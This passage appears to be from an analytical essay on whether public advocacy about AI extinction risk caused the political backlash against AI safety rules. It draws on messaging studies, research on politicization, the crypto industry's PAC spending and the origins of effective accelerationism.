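In mid-2026 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the think tank CeSIA, argued in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* that advocates were still far too quiet. He said that useful safety measures already exist but companies don't apply them. In one rating of companies' risk management, the best company scored 35 percent, while one that adopted every good practice already used in the industry would have scored 59. Segerie also cited the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's personal estimates that the chance of an AI takeover is about 45 percent if governments and companies try no harder than they do now, and about 19 percent under a strong international agreement.

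Segerie believes that most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. US groups working on AI governance employ about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. In 2023, 84 of 97 senior European Commission meetings on AI were with industry and 12 were with civil society. Of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation, only one contained the word "takeover". A reader who checked the submissions with an AI model found that about 7 percent raised loss of control in some form, but Segerie found that under 1 percent explicitly discussed extinction or human disempowerment.

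Some of this silence was deliberate. About ten organizations, most of which had publicly called for limits on AI, drafted a joint submission to an international consultation. They named no specific risk in it because they feared that officials would stop reading. CeSIA refused to sign. Segerie, who admits a stake in the matter, now regrets having earlier agreed to remove the page about risks from CeSIA's website.

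Segerie answered the objection that advocacy might make AI policy partisan by saying that it is "already partisan". Like Elmore's answer, this overlooks that a partisan issue can become more partisan. Segerie's own figures are more reassuring. By mid-2026, 39 members of Congress (18 Republicans and 21 Democrats) had publicly discussed loss of control or AI that matches human abilities, up from a handful in early 2023. Discussing a danger is easier than voting for a law against it, but members of both parties were still discussing the subject after three years of publicity.

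Segerie recommends some public campaigning, but mostly repeated conversations with officials, advisers and journalists in which the speaker names the danger. The early advocates of caution might have approved of such conversations. One reader objected that elected officials will not act on them unless voters push them to. Segerie thought public pressure worked too slowly to be the main approach.

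If Segerie is right, putting more people into this work should help more officials understand the danger, which should then lead to enforcement of existing measures. In Canada, a single employee of the campaign group ControlAI helped bring about a public statement by members of several parties and a series of parliamentary hearings. The argument would fail if officials came to understand the danger and still did nothing. There is some sign of that. The policy analyst Dean Ball reported from a summit in Delhi that many officials had heard about AI as capable as humans and dismissed it as an American imperialist idea. Segerie replied that the officials distrusted the messengers, and that advocates with no ties to American companies might do better.

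## The view that the message was at fault, not the publicity

Some people think AI risk advocates were right to go public but went about it badly. They blame the extinction framing, the demand for a pause and the narrow group of spokespeople, many of them from AI research or effective altruism. They believe a different campaign could have won as much attention and made fewer enemies. Some would talk first about jobs and children, some would build a broader coalition, and some would explain how AI could cause harm instead of relying on slogans.

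### What people in the field regretted

Advocates' own colleagues made many of these criticisms early on. Between March 2023 and February 2024, an interviewer asked 17 AI safety experts whether the field had made any big mistakes. The research nonprofit FAR.AI published the answers as *Big Picture AI Safety*. Eight experts called the field too insular, and six thought it communicated badly with the wider world. Four complained that some advocates pushed extreme or strange views, such as Yudkowsky's certainty that things would go wrong. Three thought campaigning for a pause was a mistake, while one supported a pause. Two disliked jargon such as "p(doom)" (a person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe) because it puts newcomers off.

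David Krueger, an AI researcher, thought advocates were too scared of phrases like "AI might take over", which get attention and make the concern clear. Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, blamed some of the distrust on the field's habit of seeking influence quietly. Outsiders saw a group that raised a lot of money, sought power inside companies and governments, and kept secrets. They could not easily tell whether it was acting on its stated motives or wanted power. Ngo wanted the field to be more open with the public, which is nearly the opposite of the early caution.

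The counts are minimums, because the interviewer did not raise every subject with everyone. Nobody from MIRI took part, although many of the experts criticized it. The interviews show that colleagues disliked the message at the time, but they ended seven months before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so they can't establish that the message caused the later setbacks.

### Calls for a broader movement

In 2026, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued that years of closed-door work had left the public debate to industry lobbyists and angry populists. It described a protest in San Francisco that March, which drew a couple of hundred people at most, nearly all white and mostly men. One sign read "MAY YOUR GPUs CHIP AND SHATTER", a reference to the chips that run AI.

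John Sherman, a former television producer who runs a nonprofit called GuardRail Now, told Transformer that his main concern is extinction but that advocates have to take "side roads" to reach that subject. He wants them to seek out people who are worried about their children or a nearby data center, and to recruit ordinary people to talk to their own communities. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First expects the protests that matter to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers. He calls these issues symptoms, and says the underlying problem is a set of billionaire investors and executives whom nobody can hold to account.

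McCoy's diagnosis would appeal to many more people than a warning about extinction, but it describes a different problem, because a publicly owned laboratory could lose control of an AI just as a billionaire's could.

A new messenger may not be more careful, either. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman as its director of public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the language.

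Supporters of a broader movement like to compare turnouts. About 300 people came to PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026. At around the same time, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a proposed data center in a small Pennsylvania town. Signing takes much less effort than marching, so the comparison makes the petition's support look stronger than it was, but the petitioners also got what they asked for, since the project did not go ahead.

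One reader of an appeal for a broader movement replied that they would never join a campaign focused only on extinction, because they thought its arguments were wrong, but that they would join one about the harms already visible. Leicht had warned about recruits like this.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other concerns

The extinction framing antagonized researchers who study AI's present harms, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Many of them argued that talk of extinction distracted people from those harms.

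In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this on 10,800 people in three experiments, registering their hypotheses in advance. The first experiment had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Each group read five headlines with short introductions on one topic, either AI catastrophe, AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The catastrophe headlines raised how capable people rated AI of causing a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third.

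People did not consistently worry less about present harms as a result. The only sign that they did was in the second experiment, where readers of the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the larger third experiment. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

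The participants came from a paid online panel, and five headlines are very little compared with years of news coverage. The experiments also measured individual opinions and, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It is easier for a person to worry about two issues at once than for a legislature to pass bills on both.

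Critics also blame extinction talk for drawing money and hype to AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT brought in the investment, which then made people more worried about extinction.

The quarrel between safety researchers and ethicists may therefore have been avoidable. Adam Gleave argued in the FAR.AI interviews that both groups want more testing and independent audits, and that safety researchers had been too quick to dismiss the ethicists. If he is right, the advocates' contempt for other concerns did more damage than their warnings.

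### Which messages persuade people

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, made the fullest case for leading with jobs and children. They argued that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, is a difficult example for their argument because it affected public opinion. They replied that its viewers knew about Hiroshima and that many remembered the Second World War. They acknowledged that they had no direct experimental evidence that these barriers apply to AI.

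A survey of 1,063 Americans in October 2025 tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each asking which of four messages was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about extinction did worst. Extinction was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well overall and appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Some conservatives may therefore respond to a warning about catastrophe if it involves a familiar security threat.

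This method forces people to rank messages against each other. It cannot show whether hearing about extinction is more persuasive than hearing nothing, and nobody checked whether respondents later acted. Three messages are also a small sample for judging a theme. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt reality, scored badly enough to lower its theme's average, and a clumsy extinction message could have done the same.

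Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, came closer to measuring action in March 2026. Its preregistered randomized trial measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about various AI harms. Environmental harms scored 100 on its index, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. The index probably compares the harms with one another, since the top score is exactly 100, so the 14 does not mean that extinction moved only 14 percent of readers.

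The two tests gave different results for jobs, perhaps because one was American and the other British, but extinction came last in both. The risk that concerns people most may also not be the one most likely to make them act. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) reports that AI-enabled warfare caused the greatest concern in Social Change Lab's research, but environmental harms did most to make people act. Similarly, Hoes and Gilardi's headlines could make catastrophe seem more possible without leading anyone to protest.

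Politicians may react differently from the public. ControlAI, with a staff of three in Britain, talked to parliamentarians about extinction and persuaded more than a hundred of them, from several parties, to back AI safety measures publicly.

Advocates may not need to convince voters about extinction. In the first round of research for Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), respondents supported six policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and an emergency "kill switch". As with the polls on a pause, this support may be shallow.

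In Britain, the research behind Stone's *UK AI Compass Report* included a representative survey of 2,911 adults and five focus groups. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass*, which presents the findings, says some language works with both Reform and Green voters. It also says the country "isn't asking anyone to stop", which would make a pause the wrong demand. That fits poorly with the American polls in which most people supported a pause when asked.

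There is less evidence that explaining mechanisms works. FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports that 21 percent of participants in a test of definitions said their understanding of AI had changed by the end. The two best definitions helped people see that AI detects patterns in data, and made them think of it less as a conscious being. This could help advocates, whose argument does not require AI to be conscious. It could also backfire, because someone who thinks of AI as a pattern detector may find it harder to imagine losing control of it.

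*If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* found that vividness mattered more than whether a story had one victim or many. The post recommends replacing a thought experiment in which someone asks an AI to copy a strawberry down to its cells with a description of AIs that earn money and rent computers until there are billions of them.

All these studies test which messages work on the public. To blame the message for the backlash, critics need to show that companies, accelerationists or hostile politicians would have fought a different message less fiercely, and none of the studies measures that. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that a campaign about everyday harms could also provoke the industry, which might dismiss it as a moral panic. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill on data centers addressed something many voters already disliked, and other Democrats still attacked it.

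### Whether radicals help or hurt moderates

Some critics fear that the people demanding a pause discredit everyone else who worries about AI. Most of the evidence on this radical flank effect comes from other movements. Insulate Britain blocked major roads to demand better home insulation, and the public disliked it. But Transformer reports that Social Change Lab credits the protests with greatly raising the issue's profile. More moderate groups then gained ground and policy changed, although Insulate Britain itself declared that its direct action had failed. One case cannot show whether policy would have changed without the protests.

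A randomized trial in Britain gives firmer evidence about the effect on public opinion. Boiled Frogs' *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* compared 2,573 people who had each just read a news article about disruptive environmental protests with 649 who had read none. The articles were a random sample of 100 from two years of mainstream coverage, weighted toward those with more readers. Reading about the protests made environmental issues more salient, and the effects on opinion were mixed but mainly positive.

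This is mildly reassuring for PauseAI. But the trial compared news of disruption with no news, so it cannot show whether a polite campaign would have done better. It measured attitudes to the environment rather than to moderate environmental groups. British readers had also been hearing about climate change for decades, while a protest may be the first thing someone hears about extinction from AI.

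Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab warned that violence can bring down a whole movement. In April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly written about extinction from AI and posted messages in PauseAI's public chat group. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer's essay blamed such attacks partly on advocates who raised the alarm before building a movement that could turn people's anger into politics. It also noted that climate activists have described their cause in existential terms for decades without the violence one might expect if such language reliably radicalized people.

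### Whether a softer message is honest

Soares's case for plain speech applies here too, since a campaigner who expects AI to kill everyone but talks only about chatbots and children is hiding that belief. Listeners could easily find out, because Trippenbach and colleagues published their plan to use everyday harms to build support for rules that also guard against catastrophe.

Leading with a concern is less misleading if the speaker really holds it. Many people who fear extinction also worry about jobs and children, and Sherman says publicly that extinction is his main concern. On this view, an advocate may choose which real concern to raise first, but should answer honestly when asked about the others.

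The other half of the objection, that softened messages win support for the wrong rules, is close to Leicht's case against a mass movement. A ban on companion chatbots for children, for example, would do nothing to stop a laboratory from losing control of its most advanced model. Transformer's essay answered that extinction is already last on the public's list of concerns, so advocates may need allies to get it addressed in legislation at all. But advocates won their early successes under Biden and Sunak without pressure from voters.

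Trippenbach and colleagues have a better answer. Lawmakers who respond to a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot might require safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Regulators could later use all of these measures against catastrophic risks. Britain's Online Safety Act grew similarly, from a campaign after a teenager's death into a broad system of duties for online platforms. But it still deals with harm to users of online services, which is very different from the risk of AI escaping human control.

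Trippenbach and colleagues accept that lawmakers might stop at age limits and content warnings. They think advocates can prevent this only by deliberately connecting each everyday harm to the need for wider rules. Making that connection eventually means talking about catastrophe to an audience that joined for other reasons.

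## What a backlash can and cannot show about its cause

Advocates went public in the spring of 2023, and a backlash followed. The timing is weak evidence that the publicity caused the backlash, because the warnings came within months of ChatGPT's release, and the backlash also followed the new products and the investment boom.

Arguments about the early caution also tend to confuse whether the setbacks would have been smaller if advocates had kept quiet with whether going public was a mistake on balance. The second question also depends on what publicity gained and what else the advocates could have done with their time and money. Publicity could have caused all the setbacks and still been worthwhile. Even if it caused none, it could have been a mistake if it drew people away from research that would have helped more. A simple tally of setbacks favors the caution because it counts visible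 losses, such as a vetoed bill, and leaves out any harm that silence would have done, which nobody can observe.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, shows how little a backlash reveals by itself. Suppose someone is undecided between two explanations. The publicity explanation is that the campaign was the main reason companies and politicians turned against safety rules. The industry explanation is that companies would have fought costly rules however quietly anyone proposed them.

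| | Publicity explanation | Industry explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Belief at the start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Chance of a backlash if the explanation is true | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Belief after seeing a backlash | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Chance of finding opposition that predates the campaign | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Belief after seeing both | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The third row is calculated by multiplying each starting belief by the chance below it, which gives 0.45 and 0.35, and then dividing each result by their sum. The backlash barely changes the person's mind because it was likely under both explanations. Early opposition matters much more because it is three times as likely under the industry explanation as under the other.

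The answer depends heavily on the 0.7 chance of a backlash without publicity. Someone who thought companies would probably have left the subject alone, and so put that chance at 0.3, would move from 0.5 to 0.75 after seeing a backlash. Much of the quarrel over vindication is about this number, which can't be estimated from the backlash itself. The answer also depends on the starting probability. A person who began 80 percent sure that publicity was to blame would still be 63 percent sure after both observations in the table.

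The two explanations in the example could also both be true, since publicity can worsen a fight that was coming anyway, as Elmore's critics pointed out. This probably happened in the quarrel between AI ethicists and safety researchers. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, describe tensions that had existed for several years but became more prominent with the open letters and press coverage.

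Better evidence would include when the opposition began, what reasons opponents gave, whether the same disputes arose in countries with little campaigning, and how hard other industries fought regulation when nobody had warned of extinction.

### What politicization means

Much of the political science on politicization is about the European Union. In that research, an issue becomes politicized only when it grows more salient, opinions about it move further apart, and more people and organizations join the argument. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) uses a similar list for AI: polarization, heavy media coverage and resonance with the public.

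A public campaign is meant to make more people care about an issue and get involved, so a successful one meets two of the three conditions for politicization. The complaint that advocates "politicized" AI risk is therefore partly true by definition. Evidence is needed to show whether they also drove opinions apart, and whether the division followed party lines.

Researchers on the European Union once expected more attention to bring more support for integration. Attention grew, but critics drove much of the debate. This is a reason to doubt that an issue becomes more popular as it becomes more prominent.

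Allaham and colleagues found that in American news coverage from January 2022 to October 2024, left-leaning outlets gave most attention to AI's social, economic and environmental harms, while right-leaning outlets focused most on malicious use. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 19*, expects AI to "activate existing cleavages", as trade and immigration did, rather than create new ones. If so, the parties' old disagreements about business and government would have divided them over AI even without a campaign, although a campaign might affect which disagreement mattered most.

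### Opposition that began before 2023

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) provides the best evidence on timing. The researchers studied AI policy in American state legislatures from 2019 to 2022, surveying 129 legislators from 44 states and tracing the debates behind laws in three of those states. In the survey, conducted in late 2021 and early 2022, 65 percent of legislators thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties agreed much less about how to regulate it. Among Democrats, 67 percent favored formal government regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans.

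The researchers identified four "partisan triggers": how people define the problem, what kind of rule they propose, who joins the debate, and which existing policy area the issue becomes part of. The state debates show how these triggers work.

- **Idaho, 2019:** A Republican proposed a bill on software that helps decide which defendants to release before trial. He dropped a requirement that the software be free of bias and kept one that let the public inspect it. The legislature passed the bill unanimously.
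- **Illinois, 2019 and 2021:** Both parties supported a law requiring employers to tell applicants when AI would assess their video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans opposed an amendment that made certain employers report applicants' race.
- **Colorado, 2021:** Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed a bill on discrimination in AI-assisted insurance pricing, or asked for drastic changes. It passed on a party-line vote.
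- **Colorado, 2022:** A bill restricting facial recognition won some Republican votes. It covered schools as well as the police, and six academics gave evidence for it.

Jacobson and colleagues call the tactic behind the facial recognition bill "subsystem shopping", which means placing a new issue in whichever policy area has the most favorable politics.

The Colorado insurers were fighting AI regulation two years before the open letter, so organized opposition and a party-line vote can both arise without a campaign about extinction. In the example, an observation of this kind lowered the belief to 0.30. This one should count for less than the invented numbers imply, because the insurers used AI rather than building it, and the argument was about racial discrimination, which already divided the parties. Companies that built AI had hardly organized. Only two witnesses opposed the facial recognition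 bill, one of them from the developer Clearview AI. Developers later became much better at lobbying, but we can't learn from a study that ends in 2022 whether the warnings or the money at stake caused the change.

The study also casts doubt on how much goodwill there was to lose. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that some of the early agreement was a "pseudo-consensus", in which Republicans accepted the rules because they were mild, and Democrats accepted them because they could get nothing stronger. Such agreement would have broken down as soon as anyone proposed stricter rules, with or without publicity.

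But the triggers also give some support to the early caution, because the wording of a bill and the choice of witnesses seem to have changed how legislators voted. If so, AI risk advocates could have eased or worsened the later conflict. The evidence is thin because only about 2 percent of invited legislators took the survey and the researchers studied only bills that became law.

### What opponents say, and what happens elsewhere

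In November 2025 Josh Vlasto, a spokesman for the AI super PAC Leading the Future, told the reporter David Weigel that the PAC had singled out Alex Bores because he was doing the bidding of the effective altruism movement (Weigel 2025, *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*). The remark shows that the movement's reputation gave opponents something to attack. It is much weaker evidence about why donors paid for the attack. They may have disliked Bores's AI safety law, and a spokesman would rather talk about a strange movement than about his donors' costs. Statements opponents made in private, or before the movement was well known, would be better evidence of their motives.

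Some opponents simply think the advocates are wrong. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The two sides disagreed mainly about forecasts and causal claims, and much less about values. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, argued that people would develop countermeasures as dangers appeared. Publicity may have revealed such disagreements rather than created them. But Koçak and colleagues warn that the reasons people give may not be the ones that persuaded them.

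Comparisons between countries avoid the problem of motives. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, searched 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026 for what parties said about AI and work. Mainstream-right and radical-right parties mostly described AI as an opportunity and wanted to promote it. The radical left favored restrictions most, and social democrats were in between. Governing parties were also more enthusiastic about AI than opposition parties, even after the researchers controlled for ideology and country.

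Advocates have campaigned hardest in the United States and Britain, so it is difficult to blame them for a division that appears in so many party systems. Saunders's account explains it better. But jobs are a more familiar subject for parties than loss of control, and a party that welcomes automation might still want strict tests for the most powerful models. The speeches also begin in 2023, after ChatGPT, so there is no earlier period to compare them with. Nor is there an unexposed country to use as a comparison, because news of the warnings went everywhere.

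### The crypto industry's campaign

The closest comparison is the cryptocurrency industry, which ran one of the most expensive political campaigns of any American industry even though nobody was warning that its product might end humanity.

Their main vehicle was Fairshake, a super PAC that registered in 2023 and worked with two affiliates, one backing Republicans and the other Democrats. According to FactCheck.org's profile *Fairshake*, the largest donors included the crypto exchange Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The industry spent about $135 million on the 2024 elections. Citation Needed's *Follow the crypto 2024* lists the five races where it spent most:

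| Candidate | Race | Crypto spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernie Moreno (Republican) | Ohio, Senate | $40.1 million for | Won |
| Elissa Slotkin (Democrat) | Michigan, Senate | $10.0 million for | Won |
| Katie Porter (Democrat) | California, Senate | $10.0 million against | Lost in the primary |
| Ruben Gallego (Democrat) | Arizona, Senate | $10.0 million for | Won |
| Dan Helmer (Democrat) | Virginia, House | $4.0 million for | Lost in the primary |

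The advertisements barely mentioned crypto. Bloomberg's *Crypto's $135 Million Campaign Is Undefeated in 48 Races So Far* (2024) reports that one in Ohio promised Moreno would lower gas and grocery prices and end illegal immigration. The real audience was other politicians. A former Coinbase employee quoted in Axios' *Silicon Valley's political muscles* (2024) said the aim was "hitting politicians where they are most sensitive—reelection". Porter had taken no real position on crypto, but Fairshake reportedly expected her to side with Senator Elizabeth Warren, one of the industry's main critics.

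Crypto also became partisan quickly. Fortune (2024) reports that members of both parties were still working together on crypto bills in 2022. Then the exchange FTX collapsed, which made many Democrats more worried about consumers, while Republicans grew angry at how aggressively the Securities and Exchange Commission was treating the industry. A scandal, an active regulator and companies with a lot to lose were enough to split the parties. This is good evidence for the industry explanation and suggests that 0.7 was not an unreasonable guess.

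Fairshake's reputation also shows how people can mistake sequence for cause. By the Friday after the 2024 election, its side had won all 48 general election races with a declared winner, and the industry presented this as proof of its power. But some of those candidates were never in danger of losing. In *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?*, Mueller (2025) found that 61 of the 65 races Fairshake entered had also drawn money from the pro-Israel group AIPAC or its employees. A person familiar with Fairshake's deliberations told Mueller that it entered some races because it expected to win them. Fairshake denied following AIPAC.

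According to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), Fairshake's side won all 74 races in 2026 where its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown had lost his Senate seat to Moreno in 2024. The industry spent $64 million in 2026 to keep him from winning the state's other seat, but he won it in a strong year for Democrats.

The comparison with AI fails in some important ways. Few Americans own crypto and most have no strong feelings about it, so Fairshake could spend heavily without provoking many voters. AI super PACs copied Fairshake's methods, but the public already cared about AI. Weigel found anger about AI in both parties and cited a poll in which only 17 percent of Americans wanted to see more of it in everyday life.

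Crypto companies were also fighting a regulator that was already acting against them, whereas AI companies were mostly fighting proposed laws, some of which safety advocates had helped to write. Publicity could therefore have caused the AI backlash indirectly, by helping to produce the bills that companies then opposed. But the same bills would have threatened the same profits if advocates had obtained them through private persuasion. To blame publicity itself, those who urged caution need to show that companies resist strict rules less when the rules are introduced without publicity.

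The two campaigns are also connected. White points out that Vlasto, a longtime adviser to Fairshake, went on to head Leading the Future. Chris Lehane, who helped establish Fairshake, became OpenAI's head of global affairs. The AI campaign is therefore weaker evidence than an independent case would be that industries fight regulation whatever their critics say. The connection does suggest a motive unrelated to warnings of extinction, namely the organizers' belief that the same method had just worked for crypto.

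## Where the "doomer" label and the accelerationist movement came from

The "doomer" label and the accelerationist movement are both older than the 2023 warnings, though people often blame the warnings for them. By 2008, people who expected oil shortages to bring down society were calling themselves doomers. In 2018, users of the message board 4chan turned the doomer into a mocking cartoon of a gloomy man in his twenties who had given up. Others later used the word for people who thought it was too late to stop climate change. Critics of AI risk advocacy therefore had an existing insult to use.

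AI safety researchers had also brought the word "doom" into the subject themselves, through the term "p(doom)". On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay, partly in the style of an April Fools' joke, suggesting that humanity would almost certainly fail to solve the problem and should aim to die with dignity. In the discussion that followed, one reader feared that this attitude would lead to "ineffective doomerism", and another was disappointed in Yudkowsky for "doomposting". Both objected to the despair and wanted people to keep working on the danger.

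Hostile use of "doomer" was common by early March 2023, when accelerationists talked of people being "doomerpilled". On 9 April, Proof In Progress' newsletter *Doomerism Marketing is dangerous too!* (2023) referred to "AI doomers" as if readers would know the phrase. Its writer had seldom heard of the field's leaders before the AI boom, which suggests that the boom and the warnings spread the term beyond insiders.

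According to Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, opponents coined "AI doomers", but the label was also useful because the advocates had no agreed name for themselves. Outsiders had taken over "AI safety" and then "AI alignment" for other purposes, and Yudkowsky's replacement, "AI notkilleveryoneism", never caught on. Some people at AI safety organizations in Berkeley used "doomer" among themselves without meaning it as an insult. One critic offered to drop the word as soon as the advocates agreed on a better one.

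### A movement that began as mockery

Four pseudonymous Twitter users launched effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT and ten months before the open letter calling for a pause. The name makes fun of effective altruism. The best-known founder called himself Beff Jezos, and Forbes later identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. He has admitted that his announcement was partly a joke.

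The founders of the accelerationist movement told the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen how it started, according to a transcript dated 3 March 2023 (diyhpl.us, *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, 2023). They had met in audio chats on Twitter, sometimes with only five or ten people at three or four in the morning. "We started ripping on EAs and AI safety," Jezos recalled. He said talented friends of his had become depressed about the future after reading Yudkowsky and the forum LessWrong, and he wanted to spread something more cheerful.

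Another founder, known as bayeslord, gave two more specific reasons. One was a 2019 paper by Bostrom on the fragility of civilization, which bayeslord loosely paraphrased as a recommendation for worldwide surveillance and a world government. The other was the growing political influence of Sam Bankman-Fried, the crypto billionaire who funded effective altruist causes before his company FTX collapsed. Bayeslord thought the people with power over AI agreed too much with one another.

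This history weakens the case that the backlash vindicated the early caution. AI risk thinkers did provoke the movement, in the sense that its founders would have had much less to mock without them. But the founders were reacting to a philosophy paper, a web forum and a rich donor, not to a campaign to alert the public to AI. To avoid this reaction, the thinkers would have had to stop publishing and perhaps stop raising money, which is far more than Karnofsky or the other cautious writers recommended.

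The founders were telling their own story to a friendly audience. Starting a movement is also different from attracting followers, and the few people talking in the middle of the night could easily have stayed a small group.

### What accelerationists believe

The fullest early statement of the movement's beliefs is *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published on 10 July. They start from a theory they take from the physicist Jeremy England, that matter tends to rearrange itself to capture more usable energy and disperse it. Living things do this well and copy themselves, so, they argue, the universe favors life. They say it then favors intelligence, which is good at finding energy, and organizations such as companies and states, which combine many intelligent beings.

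Jezos and bayeslord regard capitalism as a form of intelligence because companies compete for resources, and markets direct those resources to the companies most useful to civilization. They want to speed this process up and spread intelligence beyond the Earth, which they describe as following the "will of the universe".

Their case against regulation uses a result from biology, Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. In their version, the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members:

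*rate of change of average fitness ∝ variance in fitness*

The more companies differ in quality, the more competition can raise the average, because the better ones grow. On this argument, rules slow improvement by making companies more alike. Jezos and bayeslord add that regulators rely on simple models of a system too complex to predict, and an error at the top of a hierarchy affects everyone below.

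In the conversation with Andreessen, Jezos illustrated this with the pandemic. American states tried different policies and could learn from the results, while China committed to one policy for the whole country. He accepted that more variety also meant "more potential for downside".

The example shows where the argument stops working. A state that chose a bad policy could change it, and its neighbors could avoid the same mistake. AI risk advocates fear a mistake that kills everyone, leaving nobody to learn from it. Fisher's theorem does not help, because a variant that wipes out all the others counts as fit. One reader of the notes raised a related objection, imagining a doctor who declines to treat a cancer because the universe wants the patient's nutrients back. Even if the universe favors something, people may have good reason to resist it.

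Jezos and bayeslord have a separate list of replies to what they call "AGI alarmists" (AGI is AI that can do whatever humans can). They argue that natural selection will favor higher intelligence, that conscious machines will outcompete unconscious ones, and that humans would never have existed if earlier species had feared their successors. They have "no particular allegiance" to biological life. In these replies, they dispute that AI replacing humanity would be a tragedy, not that it could happen, which most people who fear extinction would find more alarming than reassuring. The founders have also said they support work on making AI reliable.

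Most of the movement's other ideas are older than the argument about AI risk. The notes credit the philosopher Nick Land with the idea of capitalism as intelligence. *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, a supporter's article in Turing Church, says the movement is really about subjects that extropians, an earlier group of technological optimists, used to discuss on their mailing lists, such as space expansion and mind uploading. The investor Joe Lonsdale described e/acc as a response to "degrowth and doomer movements", and degrowth, the campaign against economic growth, has little to do with AI.

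Andreessen told the founders that the main problem since the 1970s had been too little change, and that slow growth turns politics into a fight over a fixed amount of wealth. He blamed a culture that gives moral credit to people who block new things. Someone who believes this will oppose strict rules on AI whether the reason given for them is extinction, bias or jobs. Andreessen was already making this argument before the open letter of 22 March.

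### The manifesto and its audience

In October 2023 Andreessen published the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", an essay arguing that technology and free markets are the source of nearly all human progress. He listed existential risk among the ideas he considered enemies and argued that slowing AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, but his list also included sustainability, tech ethics and the precautionary principle. Mother Jones quotes his claim that innovation in a market system is "inherently philanthropic", and points out that his firm had invested in dozens of AI companies. Neither his philosophy nor his financial interest depended on anything the advocates did.

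In *Tech Strikes Back*, published in The New Atlantis, Nadia Asparouhova argued that disputes about AI safety could not explain why accelerationism spread, because many of its new supporters did not work on AI. They were tired of years of public hostility to the technology industry, which had grown sharply after the 2016 election. In an informal Twitter poll, the movement's followers split about evenly between left and right.

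She also said the 2023 warnings played a part. Inventors usually promote their inventions, but prominent AI researchers were signing letters about the dangers of their own work, which accelerationists found timid and disheartening. The signatories' fame made the warnings both harder to dismiss and more provocative to others in the industry.

In March 2023 the musician Grimes told the founders of the accelerationist movement that they were "freaking people out" and leading people to agitate for regulation. If she was right, loud publicity was backfiring on accelerationists in much the way it was supposed to be backfiring on AI risk advocates.

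### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and gave little explanation. Employees and investors revolted, and he had his job back within five days.

Others quickly supplied the missing explanation for Sam Altman's dismissal. Two days after it, The Economist's *The Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split* divided the industry into "doomers" and "boomers" and linked the boomers to e/acc. The same day, Lichtenberg (2023), in *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*, described Andreessen's fury at the doomers. The Daily Beast blamed them in its headline, *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI’s Sam Altman Firing Fiasco*. A hostile essay, *Disaster Altruism and the Weekend Revolution at OpenAI*, said the weekend seemed to have made more of Silicon Valley aware of such people.

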